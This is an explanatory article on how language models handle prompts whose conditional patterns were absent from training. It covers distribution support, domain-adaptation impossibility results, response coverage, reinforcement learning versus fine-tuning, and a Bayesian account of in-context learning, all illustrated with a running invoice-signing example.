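# In-context learning of conditional patterns absent from training data: what it can do and where it fails

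## What it means for a conditional pattern to be absent from training

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing to set its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The weights normally stay fixed after training, but the model's behaviour also depends on the prompt, the text that a user or another program supplies when using the model. In-context learning is a change in the model's response caused by information in the prompt, without any change to the weights.

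Researchers disagree about how far such changes can go. A prompt may state circumstances under which the correct response never appeared in training. Whether to expect a model to give that response anyway depends on what exactly training lacked. "Not in the training data" covers everything from an unknown supplier's name to a rule that nobody had ever written down.

### Predicting the next token

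A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a training text, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, point out that the source text supplies the right answer at each step, so the model approximates whatever process determined what people wrote next.

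What the model acquires this way is a huge collection of conditional distributions. A conditional distribution gives the probabilities of the possible responses for one particular input. After "I poured the coffee into my", a good model puts most of its probability on "cup" or "mug". After "I had no clean cups, so I poured the coffee into my", it should favour "bowl" or "flask". A survey of how researchers test generalisation, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), writes the general relation as

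$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the input and $y$ the response. The factor $p(x)$ is how often the circumstances occur, and $p(y \mid x)$ is what follows when they do. A conditional pattern is a regularity in $p(y \mid x)$.

### Weights and context

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 and described how it learns as two nested loops. The outer loop is training, which changes the network's weights over a vast number of documents. The inner loop, which the paper called "in-context learning", takes place while the network processes a single prompt. Whatever the inner loop picks up exists only in the intermediate values that the network computes from that prompt, which *When Context Sticks* (2026) calls "internal representations", and a new prompt starts without them.

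*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which a prompt lists "hello → bonjour" and "thank you → merci" and ends with "goodbye →". The context shows that the user wants French, but the French for "goodbye" has to come from the weights because the prompt doesn't contain it. If a prompt instead reads "Marta signs the invoices here. Who signs the invoices?", the answer is in the context, and the weights provide the ability to read English and find it.

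Many studies use "in-context learning" only for prompts made of worked examples. Lampinen and colleagues argue for a much broader use, under which the term covers any context that non-trivially improves later predictions. That includes instructions, as well as an earlier mention of a river that settles which sense of "bank" is meant. The broader use suits the question of absent patterns better, because people mostly convey a local rule by stating it. Brown and colleagues kept the term neutral on whether the model learns a task from scratch at inference time or recognises one from training.

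### Tasks and support

A task is a rule that maps inputs to responses, such as translating into French or multiplying by three. Text shows inputs and responses rather than the rule itself, and several tasks may fit the same few examples.

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives more than zero probability. For a throw of an ordinary die, the support is the numbers one to six, and seven lies outside it. A language model's training distribution has a support over inputs, over pairings, and over tasks, and a prompt can fall inside one and outside another. Nearly every prompt longer than a few lines is a string that has never occurred before. If that alone counted as novelty, models would be outside their training distribution almost all the time, so "out of distribution" means little unless we specify whether the input, the pairing, or the task is new.

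Zero probability is also an idealisation. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) note in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* that a pairing with a tiny positive probability may appear too rarely in a finite corpus for a model to learn it, so it is effectively unsupported. Outsiders often cannot check whether a pairing appeared in training, because many developers keep their training text private. Experimenters partly avoid this problem by inventing material.

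### Four things that training can lack

A hypothetical tile importer requires a second signature before paying any invoice that arrives on a Thursday. Invoices that arrive on other days need only one. A model does the clerk's job. Its prompt contains an invoice and the day it arrived, and it responds with the next step.

Suppose first that the training text included the firm's procedure manual and years of its records. On a Thursday an invoice comes in from a supplier who appears nowhere in those records, for a larger sum than any of them show. This is a new input under a known rule, and the correct response is to ask for the second signature. Statisticians call the general situation covariate shift. As *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines it, the distribution of inputs changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. (The density ratio, an input's probability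 in use divided by its probability in training, measures how large the change is.)

An instruction can also use familiar words for a task they never accompanied in training. Tong and colleagues give the example of a user of Indian English who writes "please revert with the numbers" and means "reply". Training data with a lot of programming text contains many uses of "revert", mostly in the sense of "undo". It also contains plenty of replies, but may never pair them with the word "revert". Tong and colleagues define an instruction $i$ as supported for a task $t$ if $p(i \mid t) > 0$, and unsupported if $p(i \mid t) = 0$, however common its words are elsewhere. They also count private labels as unsupported, such as a company's own name for an internal operation.

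Suppose the staff at the tile firm have always called getting the second signature on an invoice "ironing" it. Laundry and countersigning are both well inside the support of the training distribution, but no training text used "ironing" to mean countersigning. If the prompt contains a glossary, or a few earlier messages that make the usage clear, the correct response to "please iron this one" is to get the second signature. If the prompt contains no clue, the model should ask what the word means, because a human newcomer couldn't do better.

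If the training text included nothing from this firm, it would still contain weekday rules, such as shops closing early on Thursdays, as well as invoices that need two signatures because the sum is large. But it might contain no rule that makes a signature depend on the weekday. The Thursday rule would then be a new combination of known parts, and the correct response would be to check the day and ask for the second signature only on Thursdays. Correct behaviour on such combinations is called compositional generalisation, which *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* describes as recombining previously learned elements to map new inputs made from those elements to the correct output.

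Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, define this formally for chains of operations. The training and test chains have disjoint supports, so no test chain occurred in training. They also distinguish chains that are new only as sequences from chains that also compute a new function from input to output. If training showed clerks numbering an invoice and then stamping it, "stamp it, then number it" is an unseen sequence that produces the same finished document. Reversing "convert to euros, then round to a whole number" does give a new function. At a rate of 0.5, an invoice for 10.60 comes to 5 euros in the original order and 5.50 in the reverse.

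How new a combination is also depends on which of its parts were in the training data. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses two operations on strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. The test might be to do the second operation twice, which gives PLEAP. This test is a new composition of known parts if training contained every other two-step chain of these operations, but it is wholly new if training contained only the alphabet operation done twice. In the paper's scheme, chains that join one known operation to one unknown operation fall in between.

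The remaining case is a rule or concept that never occurred in training, either whole or in parts. For example, on Thursdays the firm might give each invoice a "tarn", a grade from 1 to 9, and pay invoices in order of tarn. No training text mentions tarns or grades anything in a similar way. The correct response is the grade the firm would give, even for invoices unlike any the prompt describes. Tong and colleagues represent this case as a task with a prior probability of zero.

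Fully new concepts are harder to find than one might think. If an invoice's "tarn" were the last digit of the invoice number plus one, capped at nine, one sentence of plain English could convey it, and it would only be a new combination of digits, addition and a cap. A concept is fully new only if it can't be expressed using concepts the model already has, and people can reasonably disagree about which concepts those are.

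A changed rule doesn't fit neatly into any of these cases. Suppose the training text did include the firm's records, but the firm has since moved its second signature from Thursdays to Tuesdays. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* calls this concept shift, in which the inputs stay the same but $p(y \mid x)$ changes. The training text contained an answer for Tuesday invoices, and that answer is now wrong. If the prompt states the new rule, the correct response follows the prompt, but the model has to override the old rule as well as learn the new one.

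### Telling, showing, and leaving the model to find out

A prompt can convey the Thursday rule by stating it, as in "Thursday invoices need a second signature". Brown and colleagues called the condition with an instruction and no examples "zero-shot". They noted that instructions can leave a good deal open. For example, a request for a table of world records in the 200 metres doesn't specify the table's format or what belongs in it. Some instructions, such as "Translate French to English", only name a task. Reynolds and McDonell call such a phrase a signifier, a pattern that triggers a behaviour without explaining how to do it. A signifier works only if the model has already learned the behaviour, so the name alone would be useless for tarns.

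Stated content can run to many pages. *CL-bench* (2026), a collection of tests, includes whole fictional legal systems for a model to apply. It calls this "context learning" and separates it from in-context learning by example, because the model applies reasoning ability it already has to new knowledge. On the wide definition, both are in-context learning.

The prompt can instead give examples of the rule being applied. GPT-3's "few-shot" condition used as many as would fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. Examples can fit more than one rule, a problem that stating the rule mostly avoids. Suppose the prompt lists six past invoices, and the two that got a second signature both arrived on Thursdays and were both for more than 10,000 euros. A reader can't tell whether the day or the amount made the difference. Tong and colleagues give the example "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA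 → ?", where the rule could be the capital or the largest city. Adding "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" rules out the capital. More examples help if they separate the candidate rules, so another country whose capital is also its largest city would not help.

In the third case, the prompt contains neither the rule nor examples, and the model has to discover the rule by acting. Lampinen and colleagues include this case in their spectrum, along with earlier work on agents that must seek out labels or run experiments to infer what causes what. In the office example, the model would submit invoices to the payment system and see which ones it rejects. If the system rejects a large invoice on a Thursday, the useful next trial is a small one on a Thursday or a large one on a Friday. The model gets this evidence only if it picks such trials, so it may fail because it chose poor trials, even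 if it would have drawn the right conclusion from good ones.

### Two expectations about what a prompt can do

Some researchers expect the prompt to select among patterns that the model has already learned. Reynolds and McDonell say of GPT-3 that the main function of examples is "task location in the model's existing space of learned tasks". They argue that a few pairs of sentences are far too little to teach anyone French vocabulary and grammar, so if a model translates well after seeing them, the examples must have pointed it to knowledge already in its weights. On this view, no number of examples can teach the model a task outside the support, and one natural guess is that it falls back on the nearest task it has learned. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes this possibility in a setting where "nearest" has an exact meaning. Each task is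 a linear function given by a direction in space, and training covers only the directions within a certain angle. Given a direction outside that region, a model might use the closest one inside it.

Others expect training to have produced a general ability to learn from context. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, interpret in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of a model's weights on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In their account, the examples in a prompt produce adjustments similar to those from fine-tuning, and the network applies them while it processes the prompt. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes in-context learning as meta-learning, or learning how to learn, in which training on next tokens produces a learning algorithm that then operates on the data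 in the context. This is plausible because documents constantly introduce new names and private definitions, and a model that can pick these up partway through a document will predict the rest of it better. But the 2025 paper grants that test tasks can't be totally unrelated to the tasks in training.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turn the disagreement into two definitions. Task recognition needs only the inputs and the labels, not how they are paired. Film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" are recognisable as sentiment classification even if half the labels are wrong. Task learning needs the pairs, because the mapping itself is new, as when arbitrary symbols replace the labels. In the office examples, one could test for this by shuffling which invoices got the second signature. A model that only recognises the task would respond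 as before, while one that learns from the pairs should change its response. For regression problems where training uses a known list of tasks, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls in-context learning "retrieval-based" when the task is on the list and "true" when it isn't.

The boundary between these categories is not sharp. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning might be an advanced form of recognition, if the model maps the new pattern to concepts it already had. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that a problem can be new to the inner loop but familiar to the outer one. For example, "ironing" an invoice is a new code word, but the model may have practised working out code words from context thousands of times during training. Brown and colleagues described a spectrum from recognising a known task in a different format to learning a skill from scratch,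 and thought that GPT-3's place on it might vary from task to task.

Recombination of learned parts lies between the two expectations. The prompt selects the parts, as the first group would have it, and yet the whole that results never occurred in training. Tong and colleagues write an absent task as a chain of supported ones,

$$f_{t^\dagger} = f_{t_{K-1}} \circ \cdots \circ f_{t_0}$$

so that a model could carry out the whole by doing each step $f_{t_k}$ in turn, without ever having learned the whole as a single pattern. For the tile firm the steps would be to read the date, work out the weekday, and ask for one signature or two. Either group could claim a correct response to the Thursday rule as a success for its own view. The tarn would separate them better, provided that somebody could show it was not made of familiar parts.

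## What data can determine about a conditional distribution

A model starts with what its training data could determine about $p(y \mid x)$, whether a prompt selects a task the model already knows or teaches it a new one. This conditional probability is $p(x, y)$ divided by $p(x)$. If 50 in every 1,000 training documents contain a certain input, and 40 of those 50 continue with a certain response, the conditional probability of that response is 0.8. If the input has zero probability, the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The training distribution therefore determines $p(y \mid x)$ only for inputs with positive probability.

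### Two predictors with the same training loss

The loss that training minimises is an average over inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs:

$$L(f) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ell(f, x)$$

Here $\ell(f, x)$ is the average penalty for predictor $f$'s output on input $x$. An input with $p(x) = 0$ adds nothing to the sum, whatever $f$ outputs for it.

Suppose the tile importer's records contain no invoices that arrived on a weekend. Predictor A predicts that weekend invoices need one signature and predictor B predicts two, but they give the same response to every invoice from Monday to Friday. They therefore have the same loss on the training data and on any held-out test drawn from the same records. More weekday invoices wouldn't distinguish them, and the firm's actual practice could match either.

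The same problem can arise if we state the weekend rule in the prompt, because the prompt is part of the input $x$. If no training text contained such a statement, we can again construct two predictors with equal training loss, one that follows the statement and one that ignores it. Low loss alone is therefore no reason to expect a model to follow a new kind of statement. The reason has to come from how the network generalises from the statements in its training data.

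Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this non-identifiability. Even if a model matches the training distribution perfectly, with infinite data and the best possible test score, its completions of zero-probability prompts are undetermined.

### The density-ratio bound

Data do constrain inputs that are rare in training, though sometimes only weakly. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an input in training, $u(x)$ its probability in use, and $e(x)$ the probability that the model gets it wrong. Then

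$$E_{\text{use}} = \sum_x u(x)\,e(x) = \sum_x \frac{u(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,e(x) \le W \sum_x p(x)\,e(x) = W\,E_{\text{train}}$$

where $W$ is the largest value of the density ratio $u(x)/p(x)$. The derivation needs the correct response to each input to be the same in training and in use, which is the covariate shift condition. It also needs every input that occurs in use to have positive probability in training, since otherwise the ratio is infinite and the bound is empty. $E_{\text{train}}$ is the error over the whole training distribution, which can be higher than the error on the particular examples the model was trained on.

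Suppose weekend invoices make up 0.1% of the training distribution and 20% of the invoices in use, but otherwise look the same in both. The density ratio is 20/0.1 = 200 for a weekend invoice and 80/99.9, or about 0.8, for a weekday one, so $W = 200$. A model with a training error of 0.1% could have an error of up to 200 × 0.1% = 20% in use.

A model that gets every weekday invoice right and every weekend invoice wrong reaches the bound exactly. Its training error is 0.1%, because 0.1% of the training invoices are from weekends, and its error in use is 20%. If the same 0.1% of errors were spread evenly across all invoices, the error in use would also be 0.1%, and if they all fell on weekdays, it would be about 0.08%. The training error is the same in all three cases, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

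One remedy is to weight each training example by its density ratio. A weekend invoice then counts about 250 times as much as a weekday one (200 against 0.8). The weighted average matches conditions in use in expectation, but with few weekend examples it depends heavily on which ones were sampled.

### Inputs that are supported but rare

If 0.1% of invoices come from weekends, a fresh test sample of 10,000 should contain about ten weekend invoices. Even if the model gets all ten right, its true error rate on weekend invoices could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 1%, we'd need about 300 weekend invoices without a mistake, which means collecting about 300,000 invoices.

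Some supported inputs won't appear in the sample. An input with a probability of one in a million has about a 37% chance of being absent from a million independent draws, and if it is absent, it is effectively unsupported. More data from the same distribution will eventually include a rare input, but no amount will include one with zero probability.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Domain adaptation is the problem of learning from labelled examples in one setting, the source, to predict labels in another, the target. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies a version in which the learner also gets unlabelled inputs from the target. For the tile importer, these would be weekend invoices that nobody has processed yet.

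Ben-David and colleagues examine three assumptions that people use to justify domain adaptation. The first is covariate shift. The second is that the source and target inputs are distributed similarly, meaning that both distributions give nearly equal probability to any region where two of the learner's candidate rules disagree. The third is that some candidate rule has low error on source and target together.

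Their main construction places points at tiny, equal intervals along a line. The source contains only odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only even-numbered points. For candidate rules that cut the line at a threshold, the two distributions look almost the same. The even points could all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1, and covariate shift holds either way because no point occurs in both distributions. The learner receives the same data in both cases. Whatever it outputs, its error rates under the two labellings add to 1, so it does no better than a coin toss under at least one of them.

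Covariate shift and similar inputs together therefore do not guarantee success. A related construction, in which the target occupies a small corner of the source's range, shows that covariate shift and a good joint rule do not guarantee it either. In both theorems, for any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling makes the target error at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. An earlier result shows that similar inputs and a good joint rule are enough together, without assuming covariate shift.

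These theorems show that no learner can be guaranteed to succeed on every problem that satisfies the assumptions. A learner can still succeed on a particular problem. For example, one that always copies the nearest label will be right whenever the even points happen to share the label of the odd ones. The theorems apply only when the learner has no labels from the target.

The supports in the construction don't overlap, but Ben-David and colleagues say that giving every missing point a very small weight wouldn't change the phenomenon. The density ratio in the earlier bound would then be finite but enormous.

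They also give two examples that show the risk of relying on reweighting. In the first, reweighting the source to resemble the target reduces the target error from 1 to nearly 0. The second differs only in the target's labels, which no longer agree with the source's labels for the same inputs, and reweighting raises the target error from 0 to nearly 1. The learner never sees the target's labels, so it cannot tell which case it faces.

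*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. As *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) states the result, this holds even when the source gives every relevant set of inputs at least half the probability it has in the target, and some rule in a small known class is perfect on the target. The result is compatible with the density-ratio bound, even though the ratio is at most 2 here, because that bound takes low training error as given. A rule that is perfect on the target may do badly on the source, so the learner can't find it just by minimising source error.

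Another impossibility result applies even when training and use have the same distribution. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) considers a doctor who gives each patient a range for the likely fall in their blood pressure. A standard method can make these ranges correct for 95% of patients on average, without assuming anything about the distribution. But the ranges might be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for everyone else.

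No method can usefully guarantee 95% coverage for each patient's own circumstances under every possible distribution. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier theorem showing that any method with this guarantee must produce ranges of infinite expected length at almost every input that individually has probability zero. This is because, without some assumption, we can't rule out a sudden jump in the response at exactly the input we care about.

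Barber and colleagues' own theorem concerns a weaker goal, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to use ranges that cover 99.5% of all patients, because even if all the failures fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that, when no single input has positive probability, essentially no method can produce shorter ranges than crude constructions of this kind. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating a conditional mean or median.

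These results rule out a guarantee that holds for all distributions and all groups at a finite sample size. Useful guarantees are still possible for a limited collection of groups chosen in advance, such as fixed age bands, and smoothness assumptions allow conditional coverage in the limit of large samples. The theorem about individual inputs also does not apply to inputs with positive probability, which technically include every finite prompt that could occur in training. This exception helps little in practice, because a long prompt will almost never occur twice.

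### Assumptions that permit extrapolation

To say anything about inputs outside the support, we need an assumption that connects them to inputs inside it.

Smoothness is the assumption that nearby inputs have similar responses. Suppose the share of invoices that need a second signature is 10% at 20,000 euros and changes by at most 2 percentage points per 1,000 euros. At 23,000 euros it must then be between 4% and 16%. The range widens with distance, so smoothness does little to narrow the possible responses for inputs far from the data. If the firm requires a second signature on everything above 22,000 euros, the true share at 23,000 euros is 100%, far outside the calculated range. Smoothness also doesn't remove the sample-size problem. The survey reports that Ben-David and Urner proved a similar lower bound for labelling rules that can't change faster than a fixed rate.

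If we know the functional form, we can extrapolate much further from the data. For example, if late fees rise linearly at 2 euros a day, records of delays up to 30 days determine the fee for 90 days, which is 180 euros. But if the contract caps the fee at 60 euros, the straight line still fits every record, because the fee only reaches the cap on day 30. At day 90 the line is 120 euros too high, and the error grows by 2 euros with each further day.

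Additivity means that each factor contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. If delivering a box of Spanish floor tiles costs 5 euros, Spanish wall tiles 8 and Italian floor tiles 9, then Italian wall tiles should cost 12. With ten countries and ten kinds of tile, 19 suitably chosen prices would determine all 100. If Italian wall tiles need a special crate, the prediction is wrong by the full price of the crate, and no one could tell from the other prices. Experiments on new combinations of familiar parts examine a broader version of the additivity assumption.

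Invariance is the assumption that some feature of the input makes no difference. If the number of signatures an invoice needs depends on its amount and never on the day, weekday records determine the number for every weekend invoice, even when there are no weekend records. If the assumption is false, the model may be wrong on every weekend invoice that should be treated differently from a weekday invoice of the same amount.

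Machine learning researchers have tried to make networks invariant by training them on features that are useful for the task but don't reveal which setting an input came from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the setting may carry information about the correct label, and that making two sets of inputs look alike can't create labels where the source has no information. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which adaptation fails even though the features are invariant and the source error is low.

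Records can refute any of these assumptions within the range the records cover. Beyond that range, we have to justify the assumption in some other way, such as by knowing why the firm has the rule.

### Why a network answers anyway

A lookup table made from the firm's records would return nothing for a weekend invoice. A neural network instead applies the same weights to whatever input it receives and computes a score $z_i$ for each token. A final operation called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

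$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities always add up to one, so the network responds to weekend invoices too. Weekday training changed the weights, which also changed the response to weekend invoices, even though the loss didn't measure that response. How it changed depends on things like the network's architecture, its starting weights and the procedure that adjusted them. A training method's inductive bias is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

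Reizinger and colleagues measured this in a small artificial language. Its valid strings, such as "aaabbb", follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no "a" comes after a "b". They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on valid strings only. Then they gave it prompts of length eight that broke the ordering rule and checked whether its completions still made the numbers match. Such prompts have zero probability in training, so the training data don't determine what should follow.

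On average over 20 training runs, 43.7% of completions had matching numbers, compared with none for untrained networks. Reizinger and colleagues also trained two other models with an extra term in the loss, which pushed one towards matching numbers on these prompts and the other away from it. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but their rates of matching numbers differed widely. The loss therefore can't explain the 43.7%, which Reizinger and colleagues attribute to inductive bias. The experiment doesn't identify which part of the training setup produced the bias, and its two-letter language is much simpler than English.

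The same problem exists for prompts with a tiny positive probability. Reizinger and colleagues consider an idealised model that learns from examples in its prompt by inferring which of several hidden processes produced them. They prove that another distribution can be as close to this model as we like and still give the wrong answer to a long enough prompt of examples. They measure closeness by KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same text.

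The proof works by swapping the probabilities of the two most likely answers after a few rare prompts. If a prompt has a probability of one in a billion, swapping answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 adds less than two billionths to the KL divergence. No realistic test of average loss would detect a difference that small. Low loss therefore can't rule out such a model, though the proof doesn't show that ordinary training produces one.

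Two networks can produce similar outputs but work differently inside. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models with a small KL divergence between their output distributions but highly dissimilar internal representations.

### Input coverage and response coverage

Input coverage, discussed so far, is how well training represented the inputs. Response coverage is how much probability the trained model gives to good responses to an input. A model could have been trained on thousands of weekend invoices and still give the correct response a probability of one in a million, for example because most of the clerks in its training data made the same mistake.

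Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define response coverage with a quantity they call the coverage profile:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

The profile is computed from draws of a prompt $x$ from the prompt distribution $\mu$ and a response $y$ from the data distribution $\pi$. It is the proportion of draws in which the response is at least $N$ times as probable under $\pi$ as under the model $\hat\pi$, so a lower value is better. If a response has probability 0.5 under $\pi$ and 0.001 under $\hat\pi$, the ratio is 500, which counts as a failure for $N = 100$ but not for $N = 1{,}000$.

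The number $N$ corresponds to the number of attempts in Best-of-N, a procedure in which a model produces $N$ responses and a scoring function picks the best one. Chen and colleagues prove that Best-of-N works when the model's coverage profile is good and can't be relied on when it is bad.

They then ask why next-token training should produce good response coverage. A low KL divergence between the data and the model does imply a good profile, since

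$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\log(N/e)}$$

for $N \ge e$. The trouble is that KL divergence for a whole response can grow in proportion to its length, which makes this bound useless for long responses. Their main theorem avoids the problem. It assumes that the class of models contains the true data distribution, and bounds the coverage profile by two terms that shrink as the number of training examples grows. Neither term depends explicitly on response length, and one of them also shrinks as $N$ increases. Chen and colleagues show that neither term can be removed in general. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage was the better predictor of success when $N$ was large.

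Coverage can be good while KL divergence is infinite. Suppose a response has a true probability of one in 10,000 and never occurs among 1,000 training examples. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives it zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite. But the coverage profile is only one in 10,000, because that's how often the missing response occurs under the true distribution. This low average doesn't help somebody who needs that response, since the model never produces it.

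Chen and colleagues assume that the data distribution already gives good responses to the task a reasonable probability, and that prompts have the same distribution in training and afterwards. An input that never occurs under $\mu$ has no effect on the coverage profile, so we can repeat the two-predictor construction with two models whose profiles are identical. Chen and colleagues note that adding a term for the mismatch relaxes the assumption about prompts. The density ratio would account for this mismatch, because the profile, like the error rate, is an average over prompts.

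### Whether fine-tuning can enlarge the support

A common argument holds that fine-tuning can change how much probability a model gives to its existing responses but can't add new ones. For one standard form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward, the mathematics appears to confirm this. Training maximises the average reward $R(x, y)$ minus a penalty of $1/\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model $q$. The best possible result is

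$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto q(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta R(x, y)}$$

If $q(y \mid x) = 0$, the product is zero however large the reward is.

The theorem is true, but it excludes only responses for which $q(y \mid x) = 0$. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a softmax with finite scores gives every token, and therefore every finite response that the generation rules permit, a positive probability. The theorem therefore excludes none of these responses. If a correct response has a probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0, then $\beta = 10$ raises its probability to about 2%, and $\beta = 20$ to over 99%.

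These figures describe the ideal result, but actual reinforcement learning has to find the response by sampling. A response with a probability of one in a million has about a 0.8% chance of appearing at least once in 8,192 attempts. Training cannot reward a response that the model never produces. This leaves the weaker claim that reinforcement learning rarely makes a response likely if its starting probability is too low for sampling to find it.

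Wu and colleagues tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers. They counted a question as solved if at least one of many attempts was correct. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 48 questions that the original model did not, but failed on 175 that the original solved. Both solved 2,388. Across six such comparisons, questions that only the trained model solved made up at most 2% of all the questions it solved. On a set of hard graph-colouring problems, training with the same method raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both versions reached 100% when allowed 2,048 attempts.

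The results differed when training supplied the responses. Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given responses, using the same base model and mathematics problems for both. On the Minerva benchmark, supervised fine-tuning gained 28 questions and lost 18, while reinforcement learning gained 12 and lost 34. Supervised fine-tuning gained at least as many questions as it lost on all six benchmarks.

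We would expect this from the softmax. Supervised training raises the score of each supplied token in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, so the increase is largest when the token is very unlikely. The model doesn't have to produce the response itself first. "Fine-tuning can't enlarge the support" is therefore a poor general rule, though something close to it held for reinforcement learning in the models Wu and colleagues tested, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters.

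Their counts depend on the number of attempts, and many of the tests check the final answer but not the reasoning. A zero count doesn't show that a response is impossible. After no successes in 8,192 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

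## Theory of in-context learning as inference over known tasks

If the training data don't determine the response to an absent condition, the response depends on how the network uses its prompt. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed a prominent theory of how networks do this in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2022), and Tong and colleagues build on it. The theory assumes that every training text came from a hidden, or latent, task. A well-trained model then responds as if it had inferred from the prompt which task probably produced it.

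### The prompt as evidence about a task

Suppose the training text contained two ways of handling invoices. Under task A, 9% of invoices get a second signature, regardless of the day they arrive. Under task B, 90% of invoices that arrive on a Thursday get one. Task A was nine times as common as task B, so before the model sees any examples in the prompt, it assigns prior probabilities of 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B.

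The prompt now shows a Thursday invoice with a second signature, which is ten times as likely under B as under A. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. The products are 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for B and 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 for A, so B's updated (posterior) probability is about 53%. A second such example raises it to about 92%, and a third to about 99%.

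For a new input $x$ at the end of prompt $z$, the model averages the responses of all known tasks, weighted by their posteriors:

$$p(y \mid z) = \sum_t p(y \mid x, t)\,p(t \mid z)$$

With no examples, the probability of a second signature on a new Thursday invoice is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.09, or about 17%. After two examples it is about 83%. The examples only raised the probability the model assigns to task B, which it had learned before the prompt.

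Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that ordinary training leads to this behaviour. The loss on a text is the sum of a penalty for each token, and each penalty is smallest on average when the model's probabilities for that token match those in the data, given all the earlier tokens. If the training texts come from several hidden sources, the earlier tokens carry information about which source produced the text. A model that uses this information has a lower loss than one that ignores it.

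Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from small random processes and compared the loss at each position with the calculated minimum. For a biased coin, earlier tosses don't help, so the minimum is the same at every position. For a process that never produces two 1s in a row, the previous token is enough to predict the next one as well as possible. A process that always puts an even number of 1s between two 0s is harder, and its minimum keeps falling as the context grows. The transformers' losses approached the calculated minimums in each case. Riechers and colleagues also show that performance on one pattern depends on the whole collection of patterns in training. They limit these results to prompts from the training distribution and leave other prompts as an open question.

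### Tasks with a prior of zero

Bayes' rule multiplies a task's prior by the likelihood of the examples, so a task with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero after any number of examples. As Tong and colleagues put it, the ideal Bayesian predictor can then only form a mixture of the tasks it knows.

Suppose the training data contained two late-fee rules, 2 euros a day and 5 euros a day, equally often. Individual fees are normally distributed around the rule's value with a standard deviation of 10 euros. A prompt from a firm that charges 3 euros a day lists five invoices, each paid ten days late with a fee of 30 euros. The 2-euro rule predicts 20 euros and the 5-euro rule predicts 50, so each example is about 4.5 times as likely under the 2-euro rule. After five examples, the 2-euro rule has a posterior probability of 99.9%, and the predicted fee for another ten-day delay is 20 euros. Further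 examples raise that probability but leave the prediction 10 euros too low.

In general, the posterior concentrates on the known task whose distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the one that produced the examples. This makes precise the guess that a model falls back on the nearest task. The result assumes that there is a single nearest task and that the examples are possible under at least one known task. If fees followed the rules exactly, a fee of 30 euros would be impossible under both rules, and the posterior would be zero divided by zero.

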